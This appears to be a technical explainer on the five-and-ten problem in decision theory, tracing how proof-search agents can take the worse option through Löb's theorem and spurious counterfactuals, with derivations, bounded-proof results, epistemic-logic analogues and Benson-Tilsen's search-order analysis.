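# The five-and-ten problem: does it arise only for agents that search for proofs about themselves?

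## What is the five-and-ten problem, and what would make it an artifact?

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory about agents that can reason about their own behaviour. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money, so it should take the ten. But researchers have specified agents that make no logical error and still take the five. Such an agent proves that taking the ten would leave it with nothing. The proof is valid, but only because the agent takes the five after finding it.

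Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the problem in *Embedded Agency* as their main illustration of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent can come to know its own behaviour, which makes it hard to say what would happen if it behaved differently. People who work on the problem disagree about whether the illustration applies to agents that don't search for proofs.

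### The problem as two programs

The formal version has a universe program U, which returns a utility, and an agent program A, which returns an action. The universe pays out whatever the agent picks:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent is a proof-search agent: it chooses by looking for proofs of sentences that link its own possible actions to utilities. In outline, Demski and Garrabrant's agent is this:

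```
A():
    for a long but limited time, look for a proof of
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y),
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

So the agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. If it searches long enough for a proof, it takes the five, even though the five is not better and one would expect the search to fail.

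Each program mentions the other, and A also mentions itself. The standard way to do this without circularity is quining, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A program can contain a template with a gap in it, along with a quotation of the template. The program puts the quotation into the gap to reconstruct its complete source code, and it can then search for proofs about that code as it would about any other.

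### Proof, "if" and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms plus rules for deriving further sentences from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a program can check it. The literature on this problem usually uses Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers under addition and multiplication. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express sentences about them, such as that A returns 5 or that a certain sentence has a proof. Logicians write □P for "PA contains a proof of P".

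The arrow in A's code is the material conditional, the "if" of formal logic. P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose A returns 5. Then "A() = 10 → U() = 10", "A() = 10 → U() = 0" and "A() = 10 → U() = 1,000,000" are all true, simply because A does not return 10.

Someone choosing between two bills wants a different "if". They want the counterfactual: what would happen if I took the ten, whether or not I am going to? The answer to that is ten dollars and nothing else. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes the gap well. The agent's designer intends the arrow to stand for the counterfactual. When the first half of the conditional is provably false, though, the whole is true by accident, and its truth owes nothing to how the universe treats agents that take that action. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal of Wei Dai's from 2009. In its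 original form the agent picks whichever policy has the highest expected utility, given that its own algorithm follows that policy.)

The last piece is Löb's theorem, a result of 1955 about what a formal system can prove concerning its own proofs:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

According to the theorem, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P" (□P → P), then PA proves P. So PA can prove □P → P only for sentences that it proves anyway. This is odd, because one would like PA to prove □P → P for every sentence P, and so to establish that its own proofs can be trusted.

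For most sentences, Löb's theorem merely limits what PA can prove about its own soundness, but it has further consequences when a program acts on the proofs it finds. Let P be "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". If A finds a proof of P, it takes the five, which makes P true. If A's search is long enough, PA can prove from the source code that P is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. They use the broader term "spurious counterfactual", which also covers settings that involve less formal proof, for a low estimate of an untaken action's value that depends on the action not being taken.

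### Why the agent reasons about itself at all

An easy way to avoid the problem as stated is to run the universe program with "A()" replaced by 10, run it again with "A()" replaced by 5, and compare the results. This requires no proofs about A.

Slepnev (2010) proposed the original proof-search agent in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. A reader asked under the post what the agent added to this simple substitution. The reply was "not much", except that the agent will notice if the world contains a second program that provably returns the same value as it does. Benson-Tilsen gives the same motive, which is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

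Newcomb's problem shows why that matters. A being that predicts choices very reliably offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. You may take the second box or both boxes.

Evidential decision theory values an action by what it would be evidence for. It recommends taking one box because someone who does so can expect about $1,000,000, while someone who takes both can expect about $1,000 (Oesterheld and Conitzer). Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause, and it recommends taking both. The being has already filled the boxes or left them empty, so your choice can't change their contents, and taking both always adds $1,000.

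Suppose Newcomb's problem is written as a program U, and the predictor works by running the agent's code. A() then occurs in U twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. An agent that substitutes a constant only for the choice will miscalculate its payoff. To substitute in both places, it must first work out which parts of the universe are itself. An agent that derives consequences from the sentence "A() = 1" accounts for both occurrences at once, but it reasons from premises about its own output, and all but one of those premises are false.

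### Where the problem came from

The five-and-ten problem is often linked to Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, but the example he gave in August 2009 was a closely related problem. Yudkowsky (2009) quotes it in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent can choose among several actions, where A1 is worth 1, A2 is worth 2, and so on. It has already valued A7 at 7 and now considers A6. It reasons that if it chooses A6, then A6 must be worth at least 7, because it is a utility maximiser and knows of an option worth 7. That conclusion is wrong, since A6 is worth 6.

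This example involves no bills, proof search or Löb's theorem. The agent also overrates the worse action instead of underrating the better one. Drescher later described the example as "just a simple illustration" of the need to specify what one holds fixed in a counterfactual. By April 2013 Drescher was using the name "5&10 problem" for a case in which an agent with coherent probabilities still forgoes the ten.

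The LessWrong wiki entry *5 and 10* retells the A6 and A7 mistake with money. The agent reasons that it maximises money, so if it chooses the five, the five must be worth more than the ten. The entry adds a version in which the agent concludes that it will never take the five, infers that taking it would bring any sum you like, because a false premise implies anything, and so takes it. Slepnev's 2010 post explains why this cannot be quite right as a description of a proof-search agent. The agent acts on the conditional with the highest utility, and by acting makes its premise true. If the agent's formal system proves only truths, it must then receive that utility. Such an agent can therefore take the five only by underrating the ten. Its estimate for the ten can be wrong because it doesn't take the ten and so doesn't make that premise true.

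The first reply under that post already described the gap. In its example, a world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but an "evil" source of beliefs makes the agent nearly certain that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 a payoff of 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, so checking the source's statements for falsehoods would not expose it. This is the five-and-ten failure with different sums of money, and with probabilities of logical sentences where later versions use proofs.

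Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, warned that an agent may stop at a "silly" counterfactual and then make it true by acting on it. The agent in that post avoids this with Vladimir Nesov's chicken rule: if it proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. A few months later, Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, built a concrete agent that goes wrong by acting on a valid proof in favour of the five-dollar action. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs threaten UDT.

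In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, which came out of a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein explains that the problem arises when an agent compares actions. An agent that only needs to prove "if I take this action, I reach the goal" avoids it, because the agent then takes the action and makes the premise true. An agent that must also assign a value to the action it rejects can still run into the problem, because the premise about that action is false. The note links to a comment in the August 2009 thread *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, so the discussion goes back at least to the month of Drescher's example.

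For several years the problem was discussed only in these forum posts and workshop notes. It reached a wider readership through Demski and Garrabrant's survey, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as a series of web posts in 2018, before the paper appeared in 2019.

### Three things "artifact" could mean

In experimental science, an artifact is a result that comes from the instrument rather than the thing under study. People who suspect that the five-and-ten problem is an artifact may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

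One claim is that only proof-search agents fail. A contributor to *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* roughly agrees, expecting almost any other design to avoid the problem. The forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* likewise traces the problem to letting an agent's output depend on proofs about itself, but it also says that adding uncertainty does not help much, which fits poorly with the idea that proofs are the only cause. Neither writer supports these expectations with a theorem about other agents. A single clear case of the same failure in an agent that proves nothing would refute the claim.

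A narrower complaint is that only badly written proof-search agents fail. Slepnev's 2012 post gives this some support: the proof searchers in several earlier posts were well behaved by construction, and building a bad one took deliberate work, though the post adds that one could also build a bad one by accident. *5 and 10* makes vulnerability depend on what the algorithm may deduce about itself. But "badly written" has to mean something other than "takes the five", or the claim is true by definition.

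The remaining possibility is that the designer has formalised "if I did X" badly, whatever kind of agent uses the formula. The contributor on linear logic holds this too, and describes the arrow as a hack that uses logical "if" in place of counterfactual "if". The problem may then extend beyond proof search, because an agent that learns from experience or computes with probabilities also needs some way of estimating what an untaken action would bring, and that way may be bad as well. Demski and Garrabrant lean towards this wider diagnosis. In MIRI's web version, they say they do not expect intelligent machines inferring their own actions to become a big problem. The example interests them because it exposes a confusion about what the consequences of an action are when the agent knows everything else about the world.

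### A test for other cases

To judge whether another agent makes the same mistake, we need to define the mistake without mentioning proofs. The four conditions below are this report's own test. They expand a short passage in which Demski and Garrabrant describe the general pattern, and are not otherwise established in the literature.

1. The agent has, or assumes, information about which action it takes.
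2. That information lowers its estimate of another action.
3. The low estimate is why it does not take that other action.
4. Not taking the action leaves the estimate uncorrected, or makes it true.

Program A meets all four. The spurious argument assumes that a certain sentence is provable, and hence that A takes the five. It follows that if A takes the ten, it gets zero. A leaves the ten because of that zero, and this makes the conditional true.

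Many ordinary mistakes meet only some of the conditions. A diner reads an unfair review, avoids the restaurant and never finds out that the food is good. The diner's low estimate goes uncorrected because it keeps them away, but it came from a reviewer and not from anything the diner knew about their own choice, so conditions 1 and 2 fail. Drescher's agent does reason from an assumption about its own choice, but that assumption raises its estimate of the action it is considering and lowers no estimate, so the example fails condition 2.

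Condition 3 excludes a harmless case that MIRI's version describes. A person who knows they will take the ten may find taking the five so strange that they think "I'd have to be blind" to do it. This forecast about an untaken action is absurd and rests on self-knowledge, but the person would refuse the five even without it, because the five is worth less.

Condition 4 covers two situations. In one, the agent has never tried the ten, and making it take the ten once would supply the missing evidence. In the other, program A has no false belief for evidence to correct, because "If A returns 10, U returns 0" is true when A returns 5. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent can't escape by learning more or thinking for longer.

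## How does an agent that searches for proofs end up taking the five dollars?

Demski and Garrabrant's agent is short enough to follow line by line. Here it is again, with its lines numbered and the limit on its search expressed as a maximum proof length k:

```
A():
1   look through all proofs of up to k characters for any that prove
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y),
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
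2   if one of them has x > y, return 5
3   otherwise, return 10
```

The universe program U still returns whatever A returns. Line 1 covers nine sentences, one for each pair of values, and line 2 uses only three of them. The sentence with x = 5 and y = 10 describes the two bills correctly and is easy to prove, but A does nothing with it.

### The derivation

Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

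1. Suppose P has a proof, and the search reaches it.
2. P has x = 5 and y = 0, so by line 2, A returns 5.
3. U returns what A returns, so U returns 5. That makes "A() = 5 → U() = 5" true.
4. A returned 5, so it did not return 10. That makes "A() = 10 → U() = 0" true, because its first half is false.
5. Both halves of P are now true. So if P is provable, P is true: □P → P.
6. Steps 1 to 5 used nothing except elementary logic and the code of the two programs. PA can reproduce the steps, so PA proves □P → P.
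7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. A finds a proof of P and returns 5.

The argument depends on several premises. Step 2 requires an agent that always takes the five once it has a proof of P, whatever else it has proved. Step 4 requires the material conditional, and is the only step that gives the ten-dollar bill a value of zero. Step 6 requires a formal system that has the agent's full source code, including the rule in line 2. Step 7 requires the assumptions of Löb's theorem. The argument does not require PA to prove its own consistency or assume at the start that A takes the five.

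P does not contradict the correct description of the bills, and PA proves both because A does not return 10. *Spurious Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong reference page, gives a version in which an agent goes left on the grounds that going right would bring −10.

Given the code of U, P is equivalent to "A() = 5", because P is true if A returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 10 and P is false. So the agent's rule amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the five, I take the five". The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes the same reduction and illustrates it with a choice between a coffee worth 1 and a fatal alternative worth −100. By Löb's theorem, someone who resolves to take the fatal option if they can prove that they will, and to drink the coffee otherwise, ends up dead, so a proof that you will do something is not a good reason to do it.

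The other two sentences that trigger line 2 have x = 10, and given the code of U they imply that A returns neither 5 nor 10. A consistent system can't prove them. So, leaving the length limit aside, "A() = 5" is true exactly when it is provable. The logician Leon Henkin asked what one could say about sentences that assert their own provability, and Löb's theorem was the answer. It shows that such a sentence is provable and therefore true, even though at first sight it could just as consistently be unprovable and therefore false.

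Step 1 of the derivation assumes that the search reaches the proof, but □P means only that a proof of some length exists. A checks only proofs of up to k characters, so PA can't infer from the code that A finds every proof. Closing this gap takes a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

### Is the agent rigged?

An obvious complaint is that the agent was built to fail. It can respond to a proof only by taking the five, and it takes the ten only when it finds no proof. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" and that nothing besides this design breaks the symmetry between the bills. If A instead returned 10 on a proof that the ten is better and 5 by default, the same argument would show that it takes the ten.

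The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* turns the complaint into a dilemma about step 2. If the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the two actions and takes the better one, the existence of a proof of P doesn't guarantee that it takes the five, because it might find a proof favouring the ten first. Step 2 would then require PA to prove that this doesn't happen. If the agent instead looks only for P, step 2 is easy, but the designer has limited the agent to five dollars at most, so it's unsurprising that it gets five dollars. The post argues that the usual argument confuses "P is provable" with "this particular search finds a proof of P".

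That is a good objection. The agent above is close to the second case, since it disregards every proof that favours the ten. One commenter on the post replied that the particular algorithm matters less than what an agent could be thinking in the case where it takes the five. The breakdown is not inevitable, and people usually have to alter an algorithm to produce it, but the altered algorithm may still be instructive. The post's writer correctly answered that this leaves the Löbian step undefended.

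Demski and Garrabrant reply more directly by considering an agent with no built-in preference for the five. It accepts any proof about what its actions lead to and takes whichever action the proof favours, so its choice depends on the order in which it examines proofs. If it examines short proofs first, it takes the ten in the simple universe, because the correct description of the bills has a very short proof. But they add that spurious proofs can also be short and hardly lengthen when the universe becomes harder to predict. They expect, but don't prove, that the shortest proof will be spurious in a universe that pays the same amounts by a more complicated route.

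### A malicious proof searcher

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from outside instead of searching for one itself. The agent checks the proof and acts on it if it is valid. Action 1 brings five dollars, and any other action brings ten.

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

A(p):
    if p is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
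        (A(Q()) = a → U() = u) and (A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u),
        return a
    otherwise, choose by some other means
```

Agent A checks for a sentence that amounts to "action a brings u, and no other action brings more". It treats the actions alike, and would act on a valid proof in favour of the ten just as it would on one in favour of the five.

Q is the program that outputs the proof. Slepnev needs it because a proof cannot contain its own full text plus anything else. If the universe ran A directly on the text of a proof p, p would have to contain statements about A(p), and those statements would include all of p. A short program can have a very long output, so the proof can instead refer to itself as "the output of Q".

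Now let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". Q searches all possible proofs in order until it finds one of X, and returns it. (X and Q each mention the other, again by quining.) Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, which is passed to A. The proof is valid and favours action 1, so A returns 1 and U returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its premise is false. This argument can be carried out in PA from the definitions of the three programs, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and A takes the five.

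Q has no length limit, so the gap between "provable" and "found" doesn't arise. If X had no proof, Q would simply never stop.

The example answers half of the rigging complaint, since the agent is now even-handed and a valid argument still leads it to the worse action. But the bias is now in the proof searcher, Q. As Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the first comment under the post, an ordinary proof search would accept any proof, while Q rejects the natural ones and accepts only the spurious one. Nesov called this "motivated skepticism", and it is enough to make the spurious proof exist. Q could have been designed just as easily to lead the agent to some other action, so, as Slepnev concludes, an agent cannot safely use any proof searcher whose only guarantee is that its proofs are valid.

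Q is also too slow to be practical, because it enumerates all proofs and its running time grows exponentially with the length of the one it is looking for. Slepnev asked in the comments whether some program could construct the self-referential proof directly, perhaps by following the steps of Löb's theorem, and reported having tried and failed. Another commenter sketched a way to do it by joining together proofs of the separate steps. The example therefore shows that the spurious proof exists and that an agent that acts on it misses out on the ten dollars, but it doesn't provide a practical way to manipulate an agent.

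### How the spurious proof can become the shorter one

Few designers would build Q on purpose, but Slepnev's post ends by describing how the length of proofs can lead to a similar result by accident.

Suppose the ten-dollar branch of U runs a long, complicated computation before returning 10. A natural proof that the ten is better has to establish what U returns in that branch, so unless there is a shortcut through the computation, the proof gets longer as the computation does. The spurious proof establishes that the agent takes action 1. From there, "if the agent takes another action, U returns at most 5" follows whatever the other branch contains, so even a million-step computation adds little to the proof's length.

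So the spurious proof can be much shorter than the natural one. A designer might sensibly tell the search to start with actions likely to have short proofs, and thereby lead the agent to take the five. According to a reply under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, the search probably finds the right proof first in a simple case, but is more likely to find the spurious one first in a more complicated universe.

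Slepnev also considers a variant in which the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. The five is now the better choice, but the agent may take it because of the spurious proof, without having worked out what the other branch returns. An observer who saw only the choice would think the agent had compared the options properly, so correct choices are weak evidence that an agent's conditionals are correct.

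The argument from length compares two proofs on the assumption that both exist, and *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to this gap. For an agent that stops at the first proof it finds, Löb's theorem doesn't supply the spurious proof so easily. A commenter under Slepnev's post asked whether one could rewrite the universe so that a particular spurious proof was sure to come first for such an agent, and Slepnev didn't know. Another commenter, gRR, made several attempts. Slepnev objected to an early one because "if S is provable, then S" does not follow from the code when the agent might find a different proof earlier. In one later version, the universe itself searched for the spurious proof and set the payoffs accordingly. But gRR saw that the ten would then never be available to any agent, so taking the five was not a mistake.

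The choice of an agent that stops at the first proof therefore depends on its search order, and Benson-Tilsen's paper studies agents that know their own search order. The argument from length shows that complexity removes one protection, since the natural proof is no longer short, but not that every even-handed agent in a complicated world takes the five.

### What Löb's theorem requires

Löb's theorem rests on a few facts about provability, known as the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb provability conditions. The logic text *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives the standard list. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first stated the conditions explicitly in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later simplified them.

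- **Necessitation.** If PA proves S, then PA proves □S. PA can confirm by calculation that a particular number encodes the proof of S.
- **Distribution.** PA proves □(S → T) → (□S → □T). Given a proof of "if S then T" and a proof of S, you write one after the other and add T as a last line.
- **Provability of provability.** PA proves □S → □□S. This is necessitation again, but now as something that PA itself can prove.

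The theorem also needs a self-referential sentence. For any P, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). This ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P", which for program A is roughly "if this sentence is provable, then A takes the five".

Now assume that PA proves □P → P. Each of the following lines is a theorem of PA:

1. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), by necessitation and distribution, because ψ implies □ψ → P.
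2. □(□ψ → P) → (□□ψ → □P), by distribution.
3. □ψ → □□ψ, by provability of provability.
4. □ψ → □P, from the three lines above.
5. □ψ → P, from line 4 and the assumption □P → P.
6. ψ, because line 5 is exactly what ψ amounts to.
7. □ψ, by necessitation.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

The assumption enters only at line 5. In the five-and-ten problem the agent's own code supplies it.

### A limit on the search does not remove the problem

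Every real program stops searching at some point, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, largely rules out this limit as a way to escape the problem. Critch writes □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters" and keeps track of proof lengths, which the ordinary theorem doesn't require.

Distribution and necessitation now include proof lengths. By distribution, if "S → T" has a proof of a characters and S has one of b characters, then T has a proof of a + b + c characters, where c is a constant. By necessitation, if a sentence has a k-character proof, then proving that it has one takes up to E(k) characters, where E is a function that depends on the proof system. Critch expects E to grow only in proportion to k in a practical theorem prover.

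The bounded theorem concerns a sentence p(k) with a number k in it, and a function f that limits the length of proofs. Suppose PA proves

$$\forall k\; \big(\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k)\big)$$

and suppose f(k) eventually outgrows E(m), where m is any fixed multiple of the logarithm of k. Then there is some threshold beyond which PA proves p(k) for every k.

The logarithm appears because writing down k takes only about log k digits. PA can prove p(k) for all large k in one general argument of some fixed length N. Applying this argument to a particular k takes at most about N further characters, plus the digits of k and a constant. If an agent can read proofs of up to one million characters, writing that limit in binary takes only 20 digits, which leaves nearly all of the space for the rest of the proof, though the fixed part could still be long.

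Critch's example is about cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 2 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's source code and looks for a proof, up to length k, that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. For large enough k, two FairBots cooperate with each other. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, and the bounded theorem turns this into a proof that they do. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists who were asked got this wrong at first, Critch included. The mistake is to expect that both searches will run out without finding a proof, so that both programs defect. The argument has the same structure as in the five-and-ten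 problem, but here it makes both players better off.

Critch doesn't discuss the two bills, but the theorem applies to them directly and repairs the loose step in the derivation. Let p(k) be the sentence P for the version of A whose search limit is k. If P has a proof of at most k characters, A finds it and returns 5, which makes P true. So PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k. Here f(k) is k, which outgrows any multiple of log k and would still grow fast enough if E(k) were a high power of k. Therefore, for every k beyond some threshold, PA proves p(k), and A takes the five.

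If k is too small for the search to reach the spurious proof, A finds nothing and takes the ten by default, so a search long enough to reach that proof would leave it worse off. Critch doesn't say how large k must be, and the theorem limits the length of proofs but not the time an agent needs to find them. Checking every text of up to k characters takes time exponential in k, so it is unclear whether an agent that one could actually run would search far enough.

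### The same obstacle for knowledge and belief

The proof of Löb's theorem does not require □ to mean "has a proof". Logicians also use □ for what an agent knows or believes, and then no search takes place. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) examines what happens when such an agent can also consider self-referential sentences. The idea goes back to the logician Raymond Smullyan, who saw a complete parallel between logicians who believe propositions and systems that prove them.

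If we replace "proves" with "believes", distribution means that the agent believes what follows from its beliefs. Necessitation means that it believes every theorem of the logic that describes it. Provability of provability becomes positive introspection, which means that when the agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Löb's theorem applies to any agent with these properties and a sentence like ψ.

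In S5, the usual logic of knowledge, whatever the agent knows is true, and whenever it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. Together these principles imply positive introspection, meaning that whenever the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. But the first principle also makes "if the agent knows S, then S" a theorem for every S. By necessitation the agent knows that conditional, and by Löb's theorem it then knows S. So the agent knows every statement, including false ones.

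The usual logic of belief, KD45, allows false beliefs but not contradictory ones, and it fails too. Let S be a contradiction. It is a theorem of the logic that the agent doesn't believe S, which is equivalent to "if the agent believes S, then S" because S is false. The agent believes this theorem, so by Löb's theorem it believes S after all. Ahrenbach finds the same contradiction in Jaakko Hintikka's epistemic logic, which keeps positive introspection but drops the principle about knowing what one doesn't know, and in a system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief.

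All of this depends on allowing self-referential sentences in the logic, which a defender of S5 can refuse to do. Ahrenbach answers that people can think about such sentences, so a logic of human-like reasoning needs them, which seems fair. Ahrenbach also observes that logicians already add self-reference when they define common knowledge as "S, and everybody knows this sentence". This is weaker support, because S5 remains consistent when common knowledge is added. The inconsistency comes from sentences that put the agent's knowledge of the sentence itself in the "if" part of a conditional or under a "not", and defining common knowledge doesn't require such sentences.

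Ahrenbach proposes two logics that block the derivation of Löb's theorem by dropping positive introspection, □ψ → □□ψ. In one, an agent believes something only if its beliefs are consistent with its knowing it. In the other, an agent believes something only if its knowledge is consistent with its knowing it. This repair is incomplete because the paradox of the knower doesn't need positive introspection. It needs only that knowledge is true and that the agent knows whatever the logic proves (necessitation), and both logics keep these rules. Take a sentence that amounts to "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent doesn't know the sentence, which is what the sentence says. The logic has therefore proved the sentence, so by necessitation the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. The belief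 operators in the two logics avoid this particular argument because they don't require beliefs to be true.

None of these logics contains actions or utilities, so their collapse is not in itself a case of the five-and-ten problem. A short further argument produces one, though Ahrenbach doesn't make it. Suppose an agent's beliefs satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem, and it takes the five whenever it believes P. If it believes P, it takes the five, which makes P true. If it believes this about itself, it believes "if I believe P, then P". By Löb's theorem it then believes P, so it takes the five. This result comes from idealised self-knowledge combined with a rule for acting on beliefs, and involves no search.

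Keeping one's logic consistent is no protection here: program A uses PA, which avoids the collapse, and takes the five anyway.

### Which of these requirements might a trained network fail to meet?

Logicians have proved that PA satisfies the derivability conditions. Nobody would expect a comparable proof for a trained neural network, and there are reasons to doubt that such a network satisfies them. It may answer yes to "S" and yes to "if S, then T" but no to "T", so distribution is doubtful. It may also treat a claim as true without representing that it does so, or represent this wrongly, so necessitation and positive introspection are doubtful too.

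In the derivation, "provable" has to refer correctly to what the agent's own reasoning will produce. For program A it does, because A has its complete source code. Critch notes that someone could already give a theorem prover a copy of its own code and ask it for proofs about that code. A language model can write out a sentence such as ψ, but neural networks don't ordinarily receive their own weights as input, and they couldn't easily prove much from them if they did.

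The requirement in step 2 is the least plausible one for a network. Program A takes the five whenever it finds a proof of P, and PA can verify this from the code. A network's conclusions may well influence what it does, but nobody has written down a rule for how they do, and the network can't prove that it follows one. Without such a rule, "if I conclude P, then P" has no proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. A network could still meet the four conditions in some other way, since none of them involves proof.

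## Which proof-search agents fail, and which take the ten?

Benson-Tilsen works out which agents take the five and which take the ten within one class of agents that know the order of their own search. To predict what such an agent will do, you need to know the utility each action really brings and the utility the agent first tries to prove for it.

### An agent that never misses a proof

These agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a given program ever stops. An agent can find out whether PA proves a sentence by asking the oracle whether a program that searches for a proof, and stops when it finds one, ever stops. No real program can do this in general. The oracle simplifies the analysis because the agent knows whenever a proof exists, so the proof's length no longer matters. The only part of the search order that still matters is the order in which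 the agent tries possible utilities.

```
A():
    for each action a:
        go through the possible utilities in the order set for a
        store the first u for which PA proves (A() = a → U() = u)
    return the action with the highest stored utility
        (in a tie, the one with the highest number)
```

Benson-Tilsen assumes that the universe's utility depends only on the action and that PA can prove the correct conditional for every action. Both assumptions hold in the five-and-ten problem.

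For each action, the agent stores either the true utility or the first one it tried. Suppose PA proves a wrong conditional about some action. PA also proves the correct one, and U returns only one utility, so PA proves that the agent does not take the action. PA then proves every conditional that begins "if the agent takes this action", including the one with whichever utility the designer listed first, and the agent stores that utility.

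### "Above", "dominates" and "safe"

Say that one utility beats another if it is larger, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. Benson-Tilsen's three definitions then come to this:

- Action a is **above** action b if a's true utility beats b's true utility.
- Action a **dominates** action b if a's true utility and a's first-tried utility both beat b's first-tried utility.
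- An action is **safe** if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

The theorem states that exactly one action is safe, and that the agent takes it.

If a dominates b, Löb's theorem implies that the agent does not take b, even if b is the better action. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take b. The agent then stores b's first-tried utility. For a it stores either the true utility or the first-tried one, and both are higher than what it stored for b, so it does not take b. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that the agent does not take b, then the agent does not take b". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent does not take b.

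The agent never takes a worse action that does not dominate a better one. Suppose it took such an action, a, although b was better. PA proves only truths, so the agent must have stored a's true utility. It must also have stored b's first-tried utility, because b's true utility would have beaten a's. Since a's true utility beats b's first-tried utility but a does not dominate b, a's first-tried utility must lose to b's first-tried utility. But then a proof that the agent avoids a would make it avoid a, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent therefore avoids a, which contradicts the assumption that it took a.

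### Nine ways to search

Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, and taking the ten is the higher-numbered action, so it wins ties. The agent can start with any of the three utilities for each bill, which makes nine pairs.

The ten is above the five, and nothing is above the ten, so the agent takes the ten unless the five dominates it. The five dominates the ten only if the five's true utility and its first-tried utility are both strictly larger than the utility first tried for the ten. Since the five's true utility is 5, the utility first tried for the ten must be 0. So the agent takes the five if it first tries 0 for the ten and 5 or 10 for the five. In the other seven cases it takes the ten.

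The same reasoning gives the utilities that the agent stores:

| First tried for the five | 0 first tried for the ten | 5 first tried for the ten | 10 first tried for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Takes the ten. Stores 0 for the five, 10 for the ten | Takes the ten. Stores 0 and 10 | Takes the ten. Stores 0 and 10 |
| **5** | **Takes the five.** Stores 5 for the five, 0 for the ten | Takes the ten. Stores 5 and 10 | Takes the ten. Stores 5 and 10 |
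| **10** | **Takes the five.** Stores 5 and 0 | Takes the ten. Stores 5 and 10 | Takes the ten. Stores 10 and 10 |

Both failures are instances of the five-and-ten problem, though the agent has no built-in preference for the five. It assigns a value to each action and takes the one that looks better. It fails only because the list starts with 0 for the ten.

In the top left case, the agent starts with 0 for both bills, so neither has an advantage except in a tie. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the five. The agent then stores 0 for the five and either 0 or 10 for the ten, and it takes the ten either way, if necessary by the tie-break. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent does not take the five, so the agent stores 0 for the five and takes the ten. Its estimate of the five is as spurious as the estimates of the ten in the two failures, but it does no harm, because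 the agent would also refuse the five at its true value. Condition 3 of the test is therefore not met.

If the agent broke ties in favor of the five, the same starting point would lead it to take the five. Under the definitions, there would then be five failures out of nine instead of two.

The agent takes the ten for entirely sound reasons in only three of the nine cases. In four others it takes the ten but assigns the five a wrong value, 0 in three cases and 10 in the fourth.

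### The chicken rule

Three years before Benson-Tilsen's paper, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* described an agent that avoids both failures. With PA as its formal system, it works as follows:

```
A():
1   if PA proves (A() ≠ a) for some action a, return a
2   for each action a, find a u for which PA proves (A() = a → U() = u)
3   return the action with the highest u found
```

If line 2 finds nothing for some action, the agent gives up. Line 1 is Nesov's chicken rule, which makes the agent do whatever PA proves it won't do. The name comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. In the comments, Nesov recalled arriving at the rule in April 2011, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and later noticing how well it works with an oracle.

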